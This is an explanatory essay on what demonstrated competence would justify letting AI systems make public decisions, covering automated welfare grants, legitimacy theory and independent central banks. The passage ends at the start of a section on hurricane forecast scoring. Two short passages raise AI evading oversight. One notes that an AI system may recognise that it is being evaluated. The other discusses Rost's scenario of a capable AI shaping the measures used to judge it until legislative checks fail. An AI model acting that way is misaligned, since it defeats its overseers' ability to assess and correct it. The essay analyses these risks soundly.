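# What demonstrated competence would justify delegating public decisions to AI systems

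## The question and the tests that have been proposed

Public authorities make enormous numbers of decisions about individual people, such as who receives a grant, whose tax return is audited, and which defendant waits for trial in jail. Many authorities now use software for part of this work. Some applies fixed rules, and some learns patterns from past cases. Lawyers, philosophers and scholars of public administration disagree about what such a system would have to show before an authority could rightly let it decide, and about whether good performance could ever be enough.

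### From advice to decision

A claim for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is about as simple as a public decision gets. The grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people who have no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), describes the process that followed new regulations in April 2022. People could apply only online, software searched bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, and in many cases the regulations treated the software's verdict as definitive. The same software could have played a smaller part. An agency can give it any of four roles:

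1. The system informs. It shows an official the applicant's bank deposits, and the official works out whether they amount to income.
2. The system recommends. It marks the claim for refusal, and an official decides whether to follow the advice.
3. The system decides subject to appeal. Its refusal takes effect at once, and the applicant has to ask someone to reverse it.
4. The system decides finally. Its refusal takes effect and no official looks at the claim again, though a court might.

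The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) make nearly the same distinctions in *Assessing Automated Administration*. In their scheme, automation supplies an input to a human decision, a default that stands unless a human overrides it, or a final decision subject only to judicial review.

An AI system that informs or recommends provides decision support, because a human official considers its output before making the decision. Delegation begins when an agency gives the system authority to settle a class of cases, so that its output takes effect unless someone intervenes. A current example of decision support is a model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing to select claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department promises staff will make all the decisions. The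 model still helps decide who is reviewed, and a review can be stressful for someone with a valid claim.

The line between advising and deciding is also less clear in practice than in the rules. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide for public agencies from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that users of AI defer to it even when they are supposed to make the final decision. An official who approves every recommendation has in effect delegated the decision, even if the rules formally leave it to the official.

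Appeals can be ineffective in the same way. South African applicants could appeal, but again only online. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports two figures from the organisations that sued the state: a 33 per cent error rate in the database checks, meaning wrongful exclusions, and a 99 per cent rejection rate for appeals. The rejection rate alone proves little, since nearly all appeals should fail if nearly all refusals are correct. It looks much worse alongside the 33 per cent error rate, though both figures come from one side of the lawsuit. The High Court struck down several of the regulations in January 2025. The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment after a hearing in August 2026, according to *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026).

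The challengers' complaint is largely about contestability, which is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and get it corrected. Reversibility, a related idea, applies both to decisions and to the delegation itself. A decision is reversible if the agency can undo its effects. Back pay for a wrongly refused grant only partly does this, because it replaces the money but not the meals a family missed. A delegation is reversible if the agency can take the work back, which gets harder once the officials who used to do it have left. Coglianese and Lai therefore want agencies to keep validating a new system early in its use, "before any irreversible loss of human capital".

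### Four meanings of competence

"Competent" can mean many things when applied to software. *Artificial intelligence in government* (Straub, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) collects 107 terms that researchers use for the attributes of AI systems and sorts them into operational, epistemic and normative groups. Accuracy is just one of the operational terms. When an agency is considering whether to delegate decisions, it helps to separate four abilities, because evidence for one can leave the others unproven.

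The most modest test is whether the system applies a rule correctly. An agency can measure this by drawing a sample of real claims, asking experienced officials to establish the facts and apply the rule carefully, and counting the cases where the system reached a different result. It should count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately. Srinivasan and Laird describe a fraud-detection system that California's Employment Development Department bought during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system led to the invalidation of 1.1 million benefit claims, more than half of which were legitimate. Counting only the fraud it caught would not have revealed this error. A system can also apply a rule perfectly and still make bad decisions if the rule is bad. One South African criterion for income was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, which could be a temporary loan or money meant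 for somebody else, so software that applied it without error could still turn away people who had no income.

Other decisions depend on predicting an outcome, such as whether a defendant will come back for trial. The evidence for these is the system's track record on real cases, scored against outcomes. The measure must be fixed in advance because results are easy to redescribe afterwards. For example, the number of people receiving the South African grant fell from 16 million at its start to 5.6 million in 2022. A finance ministry might call that a saving and a charity mass exclusion, but the total alone doesn't support either description. The record must also come from conditions like those in which the system will work. Coglianese and Lai give the example of a model that forecasts employment well in stable years but fails in a pandemic recession.

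Another test is whether the system improves outcomes when used. A good predictor may do no good if officials ignore it or the agency has no staff to act on its warnings. The test therefore compares the results of the whole arrangement with a baseline, usually the performance of the officials or rules that the system would replace. The best evidence is a trial that puts comparable cases through the old and new processes over the same period. Coglianese and Lai suggest a pilot that runs the algorithm in tandem with human decision-makers. That is a sensible first step, but as long as only the officials' decisions take effect, the pilot shows where the two disagree and very little about what would happen to applicants under the system.

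Choosing well between values is a different sort of ability. Suppose a system gives a perfectly reliable estimate, for each claim, of the probability *p* that the applicant is ineligible. Let *R* be the harm of refusing an eligible person and *W* the harm of paying an ineligible one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*R* for refusing and *pW* for paying, so refusing has the lower expected harm only when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *W*). If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold is 0.8. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and applicants with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 lose the grant. Data about past claims can improve the estimate of *p* but cannot determine the ratio of *R* to *W*, which is a value choice, meaning a decision about which goals or whose interests count for more.

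It is unclear what evidence could show that a system makes such choices well. An assessor could check that it weighs the same interests consistently across cases, but it could still weigh them wrongly every time. The usual alternative is to ask who set the relative weights and with what authority. Coglianese and Lai, who are otherwise keen on automation, say that an agency must specify such trade-offs mathematically and needs "sufficient statutory direction and social input" to do so.

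### Replacing officials when the system does better

Coglianese and Lai's own test for delegation is whether an automated system is likely to outperform the status quo. Under this test, an agency should not demand perfection, because the status quo is far from perfect. Officials tire, forget and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Decisions on American disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. Coglianese and Lai contrast these failings with findings such as an estimate that machine learning could help water-pollution regulators identify up to 600 per cent more violators when choosing which facilities to inspect. This is an estimate of what could happen if regulators adopted the method, so it is evidence about prediction.

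Before applying the test, the agency needs the money and expertise to build and oversee the system, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, and plenty of relevant data that fit the population the system will judge. If these conditions hold at least roughly, the agency compares the system with current practice on how well it performs the task, how it treats the people directly affected, and how it affects society more widely. Coglianese and Lai see no general legal obstacle to automation in the United States. American courts decide what procedure a person is due by balancing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the burden on government, and a system that made fewer errors at lower cost would probably pass. Gaffley reads the South African judgment to mean that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful there, but that the state has to monitor them for compliance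 with the constitution.

Whether an AI system seems competent enough depends heavily on what it is compared with. Srinivasan and Laird hold that AI systems tend to be ineffective at predicting social outcomes such as reoffending. Coglianese and Lai cite research in which an algorithm would have done better than judges at bail decisions. Both can be true, since a poor predictor may still beat the people now making the predictions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) reports similarly mixed results in the wider literature, where some algorithms replicated bias and entrenched inequality while others may improve on biased or inattentive judges. An agency can also make a system look better by comparing it with an office that the agency has left understaffed. Srinivasan and Laird therefore want the comparison to include better software without AI, simpler forms, and more help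 for human reviewers.

A system may also do better than the status quo on one measure and worse on another. Coglianese and Lai would let a postal service accept a few more sorting mistakes for a large saving, but would not accept that trade-off in identifying safety risks on oil rigs. Whether a system is "better than the status quo" therefore depends on a value choice that somebody has to make before comparing the two.

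### Conditions besides performance

Srinivasan and Laird's AI Fit Assessment requires more than a favourable comparison. It has four criteria: evidence that this system works for this use, the quality of the data, the agency's readiness to run and monitor the system, and the results of a risk assessment. A vendor's refusal to answer questions counts as a red flag. The agency repeats the assessment during development and after launch, and each time decides afresh whether to continue or roll the system back, regardless of how much it has already spent.

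These conditions govern the agency's conduct, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds others that the public could invoke. It argues that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" in public agencies, and that reason-giving, participation and review are also first-order requirements. If an agency cuts its rate of wrongful refusals from 10 per cent to 5, it does a great deal of good on average, but the people it still wrongly refuses gain nothing from that average and need a reason and a route to correction. Coglianese and Lai could reply that their comparison covers effects on applicants, so poor treatment would count against the system. But their comparison would still allow enough speed and accuracy to outweigh a bad appeal process, which a requirement would not.

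Another condition is that a human remains responsible. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) defines automated decision-making as delegation by an agent capable of accountability, meaning a human. That person keeps full responsibility as long as there is a reasonable guarantee that the system only carries out their will, and they understand how using it shapes their own beliefs. Officials often cannot meet this standard because they are not in a position to understand what the system can do or how it reaches its outputs.

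### Competence and the right to decide

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that much of this debate skips the prior question of legitimacy, meaning an institution's right to make binding decisions. They argue that writers on automated systems keep replacing that right with something else.

One substitute is public acceptance. Social scientists in the tradition of Max Weber call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. But people can be mistaken. The public thought Enron and Volkswagen were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more mistakes of this kind with automated systems, because people seldom re-examine what they deal with every day, computation looks objective, and much of the software is proprietary. They still think measuring belief is useful, because an institution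 that needs public support will respond when it loses that support.

The other substitute is quality. Stone and Mittelstadt use the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who holds power, how they exercise it, and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern the "how", and expertise concerns both the "how" and the ends. None of them answers the "who" question of why this person or body may decide. If you are an excellent investor and your friend is reckless with money, you would manage her finances better than she does, but you have no right to take them over.

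The example is a good one, but it only partly applies to a benefit claim. Your friend is entitled to run her own finances, but no applicant is entitled to decide her own claim. The agency will decide it with or without software, under powers the legislature gave it. If the agency already has the right to decide, better performance seems an excellent reason to change its tools. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that automation used inside an already coercive system creates no new need for justification. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that already legitimate power needs no further justification. They are concerned with new relations of power, as when an outside company's engineers in effect make policy decisions, or when software changes what the old decision-maker can do. Whether that has happened depends on the system. The objection is weak if a statute fixes the threshold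 for refusing a claim, and strong if a contractor chose the threshold and no official can explain it.

Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, think that power can be legitimate because it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. On that view, competence could be enough. Stone and Mittelstadt reject that view and consider other sources of authority. They argue that consent is inadequate because a destitute applicant has nowhere else to apply, and that appeals to reasons everyone could accept cannot settle details such as acceptable error rates. They are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which legislatures and regulators set the limits and experts decide the technical questions within them. Parliaments already regulate insurers this way, without setting individual premiums.

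### Decisions that may have to stay with people

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a legislature is not free to authorise AI systems for every kind of decision. It describes a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. It holds that a human must take part in making these decisions, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing outputs afterwards does not count. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers lack the compassion and wisdom for certain decisions. Engin and colleagues leave open how good the outputs might become. They argue instead that authority must trace back to a person whom others can sanction, remove or overrule, and that using a second AI system to review the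 first only makes the chain longer.

They add that greater capability makes the problem worse, because officials are less able to meaningfully second-guess a system that performs better and face more pressure to defer to it. A system deep inside public infrastructure can also leave later governments with no practical way to withdraw the delegation.

One difficulty is that the core may be very large. In South Africa, refusing a subsistence grant touches a constitutional right, so a strict reading would put even the simplest benefit claims inside the core. Engin and colleagues leave others to draw the boundary in fields such as welfare. Another difficulty is that their picture of older government can also be used to argue against them. A minister answered to parliament for every decision made under the minister's authority, including thousands the minister never saw. If accountability could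 survive that distance, perhaps it can survive software for which a named official answers. Engin and colleagues can fairly respond that the minister's decisions were made by a human clerk, whom someone could question.

### The nine cases

Each of nine cases tests one of these conditions. Independent central banks concern when voters may hand power to experts at all. Hurricane forecasting is an example of a verified track record, and bail algorithms test the comparison with human officials when some outcomes stay hidden. Australia's Robodebt scheme concerns people's ability to contest decisions. Amsterdam's Smart Check concerns the value of a trial before delegation, and Canada's impact levels tie automation to how easily a decision can be reversed. AI judges raise the problem of testing competence when the right answer is disputed, and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed testing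 them by their persuasiveness. Albania's AI minister and the Emirates' AI agents concern whether evidence has to come before delegation. AI systems that help govern other AI systems concern whether an evaluation means much when the system may recognise that it is being evaluated.

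## Independent central banks: when voters hand power to experts

A central bank controls a country's money supply and sets its short-term interest rates. When it raises rates, loans cost more, people and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. In most rich democracies, unelected economists and bankers make these decisions, and the government cannot give them orders or easily dismiss them. This power has a more developed theory behind it than any other that democracies have given to experts.

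The reason economists usually give for making central banks independent has little to do with central bankers' expertise in monetary policy.

### The commitment problem

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), showed that a government with good intentions and full information can still end up with bad policy if it decides afresh each time. Robert Barro and David Gordon, in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), reduced the case of inflation to a few lines of algebra. Their policymaker tries to keep this loss as small as possible:

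*L* = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. The first term is the harm from inflation, and *a* measures how much the policymaker minds it. The second term is the gain from surprise inflation, and *b* measures how much the policymaker values it. If prices rise faster than workers expected, labour becomes cheaper for a while, so firms hire more people and output goes up.

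People form their expectations before the policymaker chooses π. With πᵉ fixed, extra inflation adds harm at the rate *a*π and gain at the rate *b*, so the policymaker raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a*. But workers and firms can do this calculation too, so they expect *b*/*a* from the start. Nobody is surprised and output does not rise, which leaves only the harm, *b*²/(2*a*). If the policymaker could make a binding promise of zero inflation, people would expect zero inflation and there would be no loss.

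Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The policymaker's loss is then:

| | People expect 0 | People expect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker chooses 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Policymaker chooses 2 | −2 | 2 |

Choosing 2 per cent gives the smaller loss whatever people expect. Promising zero is therefore not enough, because once people believe the promise, the policymaker gains by breaking it. Keeping the promise when nobody believes it is worse still, because wages are then too high and firms lay people off. So the country gets 2 per cent inflation and a loss of 2, although everyone would prefer the outcome in the top left corner.

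The policymaker in this model already knows exactly how the economy works, so better forecasts would not change the result. Giving the decision to someone with different priorities whom the government cannot overrule would help. Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), proposed a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker's *a* is 4, inflation falls to 0.5, and society's loss by its own measure falls from 2 to 0.125. In Rogoff's fuller model, however, such a banker does too little to soften recessions.

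Bennett McCallum objected to this argument in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), pointing out that such arrangements only move the commitment problem. A government tempted to break a promise about inflation will also be tempted to break its promise to leave the bank alone. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), raised another objection in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), writing that he had never encountered the temptation to create surprise inflation. He thought the better argument, though still one about incentives, was that interest rates work slowly and politicians face elections soon.

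### Whether independence lowers inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. They scored each central bank by combining two earlier indices of legal independence. Average inflation was around 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which scored highest, and around 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which scored lowest. Growth and unemployment in these countries were unrelated to independence. This fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which commitment removes excess inflation without reducing output.

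The evidence linking independence to low inflation is also a correlation across 16 countries. Adam Posen, in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993), argued that low inflation needs a political lobby, typically the financial sector, and that the same lobby wins independence for the central bank. Germans who remembered hyperinflation might have punished an inflationary government even if the Bundesbank had not been independent. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (1997), found that independence explained little once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade.

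A central bank can also be independent in law but not in practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation, though the causation may run the other way, since high inflation gets governors fired.

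Later studies followed reforms over time. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, 2008) found that making a central bank independent reduced inflation most in countries with middling constraints on politicians. Where constraints were weak, governments ignored the new law, and where they were strong, policy needed less correction. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan, 2010) pooled 59 studies and found clear publication bias, but also a real effect that remained after correcting for it. *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Thomas Drechsel, 2024) used records of presidents' contacts with Fed officials and historical evidence of Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed chairman Arthur Burns. It estimated that such pressure raised prices for years without raising output.

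So independence probably does lower inflation, but by less than the early charts suggested and only if governments respect it. These comparisons provide very little evidence about expertise, because governments that set interest rates themselves had economists too. The difference was whether the experts made the final decision. In Britain before 1997, for example, the Bank of England advised and the Chancellor decided.

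### Setting the goal and choosing the instrument

Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target, now 2 per cent, and a committee at the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate it thinks will meet the target. Economists say such a bank has instrument independence but not goal independence. If an AI system handled benefit claims under the same arrangement, the government would decide how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments, and the system would estimate who is ineligible.

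In practice the line is often less clear. Congress told the Fed to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* notes that the two goals have no order of priority. The Fed itself chose the 2 per cent target, in 2012. When inflation and unemployment are both high, an unelected committee makes a value choice about which to tackle first.

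### Tucker's principles for delegation

Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, gives the fullest account of when such delegation is acceptable. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he argues that expertise is necessary for delegation but not sufficient, because experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. He repeats this point in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. Tax policy needs at least as much expertise as monetary policy, yet, as Blinder observed, every democracy leaves it to elected officials. Advisers cannot provide commitment, because a minister can always ignore them.

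Tucker would therefore let a legislature insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only after wide public debate, and only if seven conditions hold:

1. The legislature can specify the goal. An inflation target qualifies, and "the public interest" does not.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost, as with the damage that high inflation does.
3. There is a problem of credible commitment, so that politicians who kept the power would predictably fail to do what they and their voters want in the long run.
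4. The agency's instruments are likely to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge its performance. Interest rates pass more easily than the huge bond purchases that central banks began after 2008, whose effects economists understand less well.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or values, or shift the balance of political power. Tucker's examples of what this rules out are tax and social security.
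6. The legislature is able to oversee the agency's conduct and, as a separate matter, to judge whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. The society can give the agency's leaders enough esteem that they care more about doing the job well than about being popular.

The fifth condition is harder for central banks to meet than it looks, because every change in interest rates moves money between savers and borrowers. Tucker accepts such side effects and objects only when the agency has to choose who should gain.

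Five further principles concern how to delegate. The law must state the agency's purpose and powers, and set an objective that outsiders can monitor and the public can understand. If there are several objectives, the law must rank them. It must also say who decides and how. Tucker wants a committee in which each member has one vote, with long, staggered terms and appointments that need the agreement of more than one politician, so that nobody can fill it with allies. The agency must publish the principles it will follow in using its discretion. It must release enough information for the legislature and independent researchers to check its forecasts and the design of the regime. Finally, the law must say in advance what happens in an emergency, including who may extend the agency's powers.

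Tucker sets extra conditions for an agency with several missions, including a separate committee for each mission. He also asks agency leaders to stay out of political questions beyond their mandate.

These principles would remove power from some existing agencies. Bank supervisors, for example, usually can't publish what they know about a bank's health, so nobody can judge their work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. He also objects to regulators with several vague, unranked goals, because whoever appoints their leaders can change the policy without changing the law.

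Summers, whose paper with Alesina had done much to popularise central bank independence, told Tucker in 2017 that independence might no longer be defensible in its current form. Inflation was then too low, so a safeguard against politicians who wanted more of it seemed unnecessary, and central banks were making decisions about credit and government debt that looked political. Tucker replied that commitment matters in a slump too. Politicians who tried to provide the stimulus economies needed after 2008 would have angered savers, and nobody would have trusted them not to inflate away the public debt. He also defended independence on constitutional grounds, because inflation works like a tax and a government that controls the money supply could impose it without asking the legislature.

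### Expertise and authority

In his principles, Tucker assumes that a legislature may delegate its power to experts. Philosophers have asked whether experts could have authority in their own right.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gave the most influential argument that better decisions can make an authority legitimate. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people do better at following the reasons they already have by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. Central banks fit this well. Voters already have reason to want stable prices over the long run, but their representatives predictably fail to deliver them, so a country gets more of what it wants by treating the bank's decisions as binding. The argument doesn't depend on consent, and people need not understand the bank's reasoning as long as they can assess its results. Raz excluded matters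 on which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry, even though an expert might make a happier choice for you.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better therefore have the right to rule. Even if some people do know better, citizens can reasonably disagree about who they are, and any group we pick for its expertise may share biases that nobody knows how to detect. Many central bankers, for example, have worked in finance, and one could suspect, without being able to prove it, that they worry too much about inflation and too little about jobs.

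A follower of Raz can answer that an authority is legitimate because people act better on their own reasons by obeying it, not just because it knows more. I doubt that this fully meets Estlund's point, since somebody still has to judge whether they do, and people will disagree about that too. The more practical answer is that a central bank holds power borrowed from the legislature, which can take it back by changing the law. This seems right to me, but it gives expertise the smaller role of explaining why the legislature chose this body. The rest of us have to accept the bank's decisions because of the vote.

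Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, make a related distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and authorisation, and output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Central banks have a lot of output legitimacy but rather little input legitimacy, which is risky because results are sometimes bad. When American inflation passed 9 per cent in 2022, an institution whose only claim to power was its record would have been in trouble. Tucker argues that voters can keep their faith in the system of government after a disaster because they can vote out the people in charge, which they cannot do with central bankers.

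It is unclear how much people value input for its own sake. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment by Engel and colleagues in which participants earned money at a tedious task and were then asked to pay a 30 per cent tax, which went to one of ten charities. Participants could pay to have the charity chosen by one of several voting schemes instead of at random. The more influence a scheme gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most also believed, correctly, that other voters liked the same charities they did. Engel concludes that they wanted a vote mainly to get the result they preferred. However, the experiment measures acceptance rather than the right to decide, and a tax that funds charities is very different from an interest rate that puts people out of work.

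German constitutional law requires all state authority to derive from the people, whatever citizens prefer. Engel explains that an act of government ideally needs two links back to them. The substantive link is a decision of parliament, which must be an explicit delegation in a statute if the act interferes with freedom or property. The personal link is a chain of appointments in which voters elect parliament, parliament chooses the government, and the government consents to the appointment of the official who decides. Exceptions need explicit justification, which superior expertise can sometimes provide. An independent central bank weakens this chain because its governors take no instructions from anyone voters can remove. Parliament amended the constitution to allow such a bank, and the Federal Constitutional Court accepted it in its 1993 Maastricht judgment on the ground that an independent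 bank protects the currency better. Tucker describes the central bank as the only independent agency German law formally permits, though he suspects practice is looser.

### The Federal Reserve in 2026

McCallum objected that a government can break its promise to leave the experts alone. President Trump, who wants much lower interest rates, is now testing that promise in the United States. In August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause", and Trump cited an allegation, which Cook denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board.

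On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to fire officials (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). In one, it held that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, abandoning a 91-year-old precedent. In the other, it voted 5 to 4 to let Cook keep her job at the Fed while she fights her dismissal. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that removal with no notice and no judicial check would turn the Fed's protection into "little more than at-will employment". The Court treated the Fed differently partly because of history. Roberts recalled the financial panics that followed the last time the country gave up an independent bank (NPR, 2026, *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*). Superior expertise can hardly explain the exception, since the other agencies have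 experts too.

The protection is narrow because a president can still fire a governor by establishing cause more carefully, as Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out. In October the White House set up a committee to investigate Cook. All three members are Trump appointees, and one had already said there was cause to fire her, as her lawyers complain in Rugaber's *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). By mid-November she had declined to appear at a hearing planned for December, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

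Shared control over appointments, which Tucker recommends, is another check. The Senate has to confirm new Fed governors, and *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports the journalist Nick Timiraos's view that the Democrats' victory in November's Senate elections may therefore be the strongest obstacle yet to Trump's plans for the Fed.

The Fed may be giving outsiders less information to judge it by. Kevin Warsh, its chair since May, is reducing the number of votes on interest rates and disclosing far less than his predecessors, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting. Tucker's principles require transparency as well as insulation, so a central bank could preserve its independence from the president and still fail to meet them.

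### Putting an AI system in the central banker's place

Several of Tucker's conditions apply to the task, whoever performs it. The goal must be clear, public preferences must be stable, and no big choice about distribution or values can be left open. These conditions are no harder for an AI system to meet than for a committee. The condition about instruments is harder for an AI system to meet, because a new system is itself an untried instrument. Outside experts would also need enough access to test it, which a vendor may refuse.

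Most public uses of AI fail the commitment condition. A benefits agency has no obvious reason to promise one thing and then do another, so the central bank argument does not support putting its software beyond a minister's authority. The agency may still have good reason to use the software, but as a tool that the minister controls and answers for. Tucker recognises fair adjudication as another reason to insulate decisions from politics, and that might apply to individual claims, but he denies that it can justify a power to make rules.

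A program that sets interest rates doesn't run for re-election, but it can solve a commitment problem only if it is hard to change. Firing a Fed governor now takes notice, a chance to respond and probably a lawsuit. Rewriting a model's instructions could take an afternoon, and the public might never hear of it. To make the commitment credible, the law would have to protect the system's configuration much as it protects a governor's job. That protection would also make a faulty system harder to withdraw. Tucker's compromise for central banks lets the legislature openly change the regime but bars ministers from overriding individual decisions. The same rule could govern software, provided the legislature can tell when the software is failing.

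Other conditions depend on the decision-makers being human. The wish to protect their careers and reputations constrains central bankers, but an AI system has neither. It might not need them if its training gave it the right goal, but the public would then need evidence that the training worked. A voting committee is useful because its members notice different things and disagree in public, while ten copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes.

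Appointing a model also differs from appointing a person. Legislators can question a nominee about her views, and her past speeches and votes are on record. Engel reports tests of four large language models on three moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In the version where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley, all four models were more willing to act than human participants were. In the other two versions, Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three models were quite willing. These dilemmas don't test how well a model would set interest rates, but the results suggest that an agency choosing between vendors may also be choosing between sets of values that none of the vendors has disclosed.

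The German chain of authorisation breaks at a similar point. A statute can supply the substantive link for a decision by software, but the personal link requires someone who holds office, which software does not. Since 2017 German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the case leaves no room for discretion. An official who adopts a system's output could supply the personal link, but only by actually making the decision, and automation bias makes it doubtful that this would happen.

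*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines what happens to these arrangements as the gap in ability grows. It treats central banks as the best model of accountability between experts and laypeople. The banks publish minutes, their governors testify, and politicians choose the governors' successors. All three checks work because legislators, with the help of their own economists, can judge whether the bank met its target and whether its explanation makes sense. The checks also back each other up, so a secretive bank still has to face a committee and its governor can still lose the job.

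Rost then imagines an AI system that is far more capable than any human institution, has a limited mandate and sincerely tries to fulfil it. Legislators could not follow its reasoning, evaluate its testimony or tell whether it deserved to be replaced. The three checks would fail together because they all depend on the ability to judge the system independently. Raz's route to legitimacy would also become difficult, because the system might change the economy so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate and shape the measures people use to assess its record.

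He also expects its mandate to grow. A legislature that sees good results in one field will be tempted to hand over another, and each vote will be democratic. Central banks offer some support for this, since they came out of the 2008 crisis with new regulatory powers and much larger balance sheets. Tucker thinks this happened partly because of an unspoken assumption that the most capable institution should get whatever powers were missing.

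Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by applying democratic standards to something that by definition exceeds human understanding. He answers that the same standards produce mixed results when applied to existing institutions. That shows the standards can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superhuman system could meet them. He also goes too far in saying that replacing personnel has no analogue for an AI system. Replacing a model is easier than replacing a governor, but it lacks the deterrent effect that fear of dismissal or disgrace has on a governor.

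Public bodies today use much narrower systems than the one Rost imagines, so the gap is closer to the one between a legislator and a central banker. A legislature can still use his analysis to check whether it could discover a failure without relying on the system itself. Rost suggests confining AI authority to fields where outsiders can judge it by outcomes. Monetary policy only partly qualifies. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, but a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect, and oil prices, wars and government budgets also move inflation in the meantime. Economists still argue about how much credit central banks deserve for the low inflation of the 1990s.

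## Hurricane forecasts: what a verified track record looks like

A hurricane forecast is much easier to check than an interest-rate decision. Within five days the storm's actual path is known, and anyone can measure how far off the forecast was. The US government's National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, publishes these measurements every year. Since June 2025 its forecasters have used AI models alongside older ones, and the Center scores all the models and its own forecasts in the same way.

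### How the Center scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed for eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, specialists review all the data on each storm and draw up a "best track", which gives its position and maximum wind speed at six-hour intervals. The Center's *Forecast Verification* defines track error as the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and intensity error as the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

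Some storms are harder to forecast than others, so a small average error may only mean that the season was easy. The Center therefore also calculates skill, which is the percentage by which a forecast improves on a baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For tracks, the baseline is a simple statistical model called CLIPER5. It predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, ignoring the current state of the atmosphere. A forecast that does no better than CLIPER5 has zero skill, and a perfect forecast has 100 per cent.

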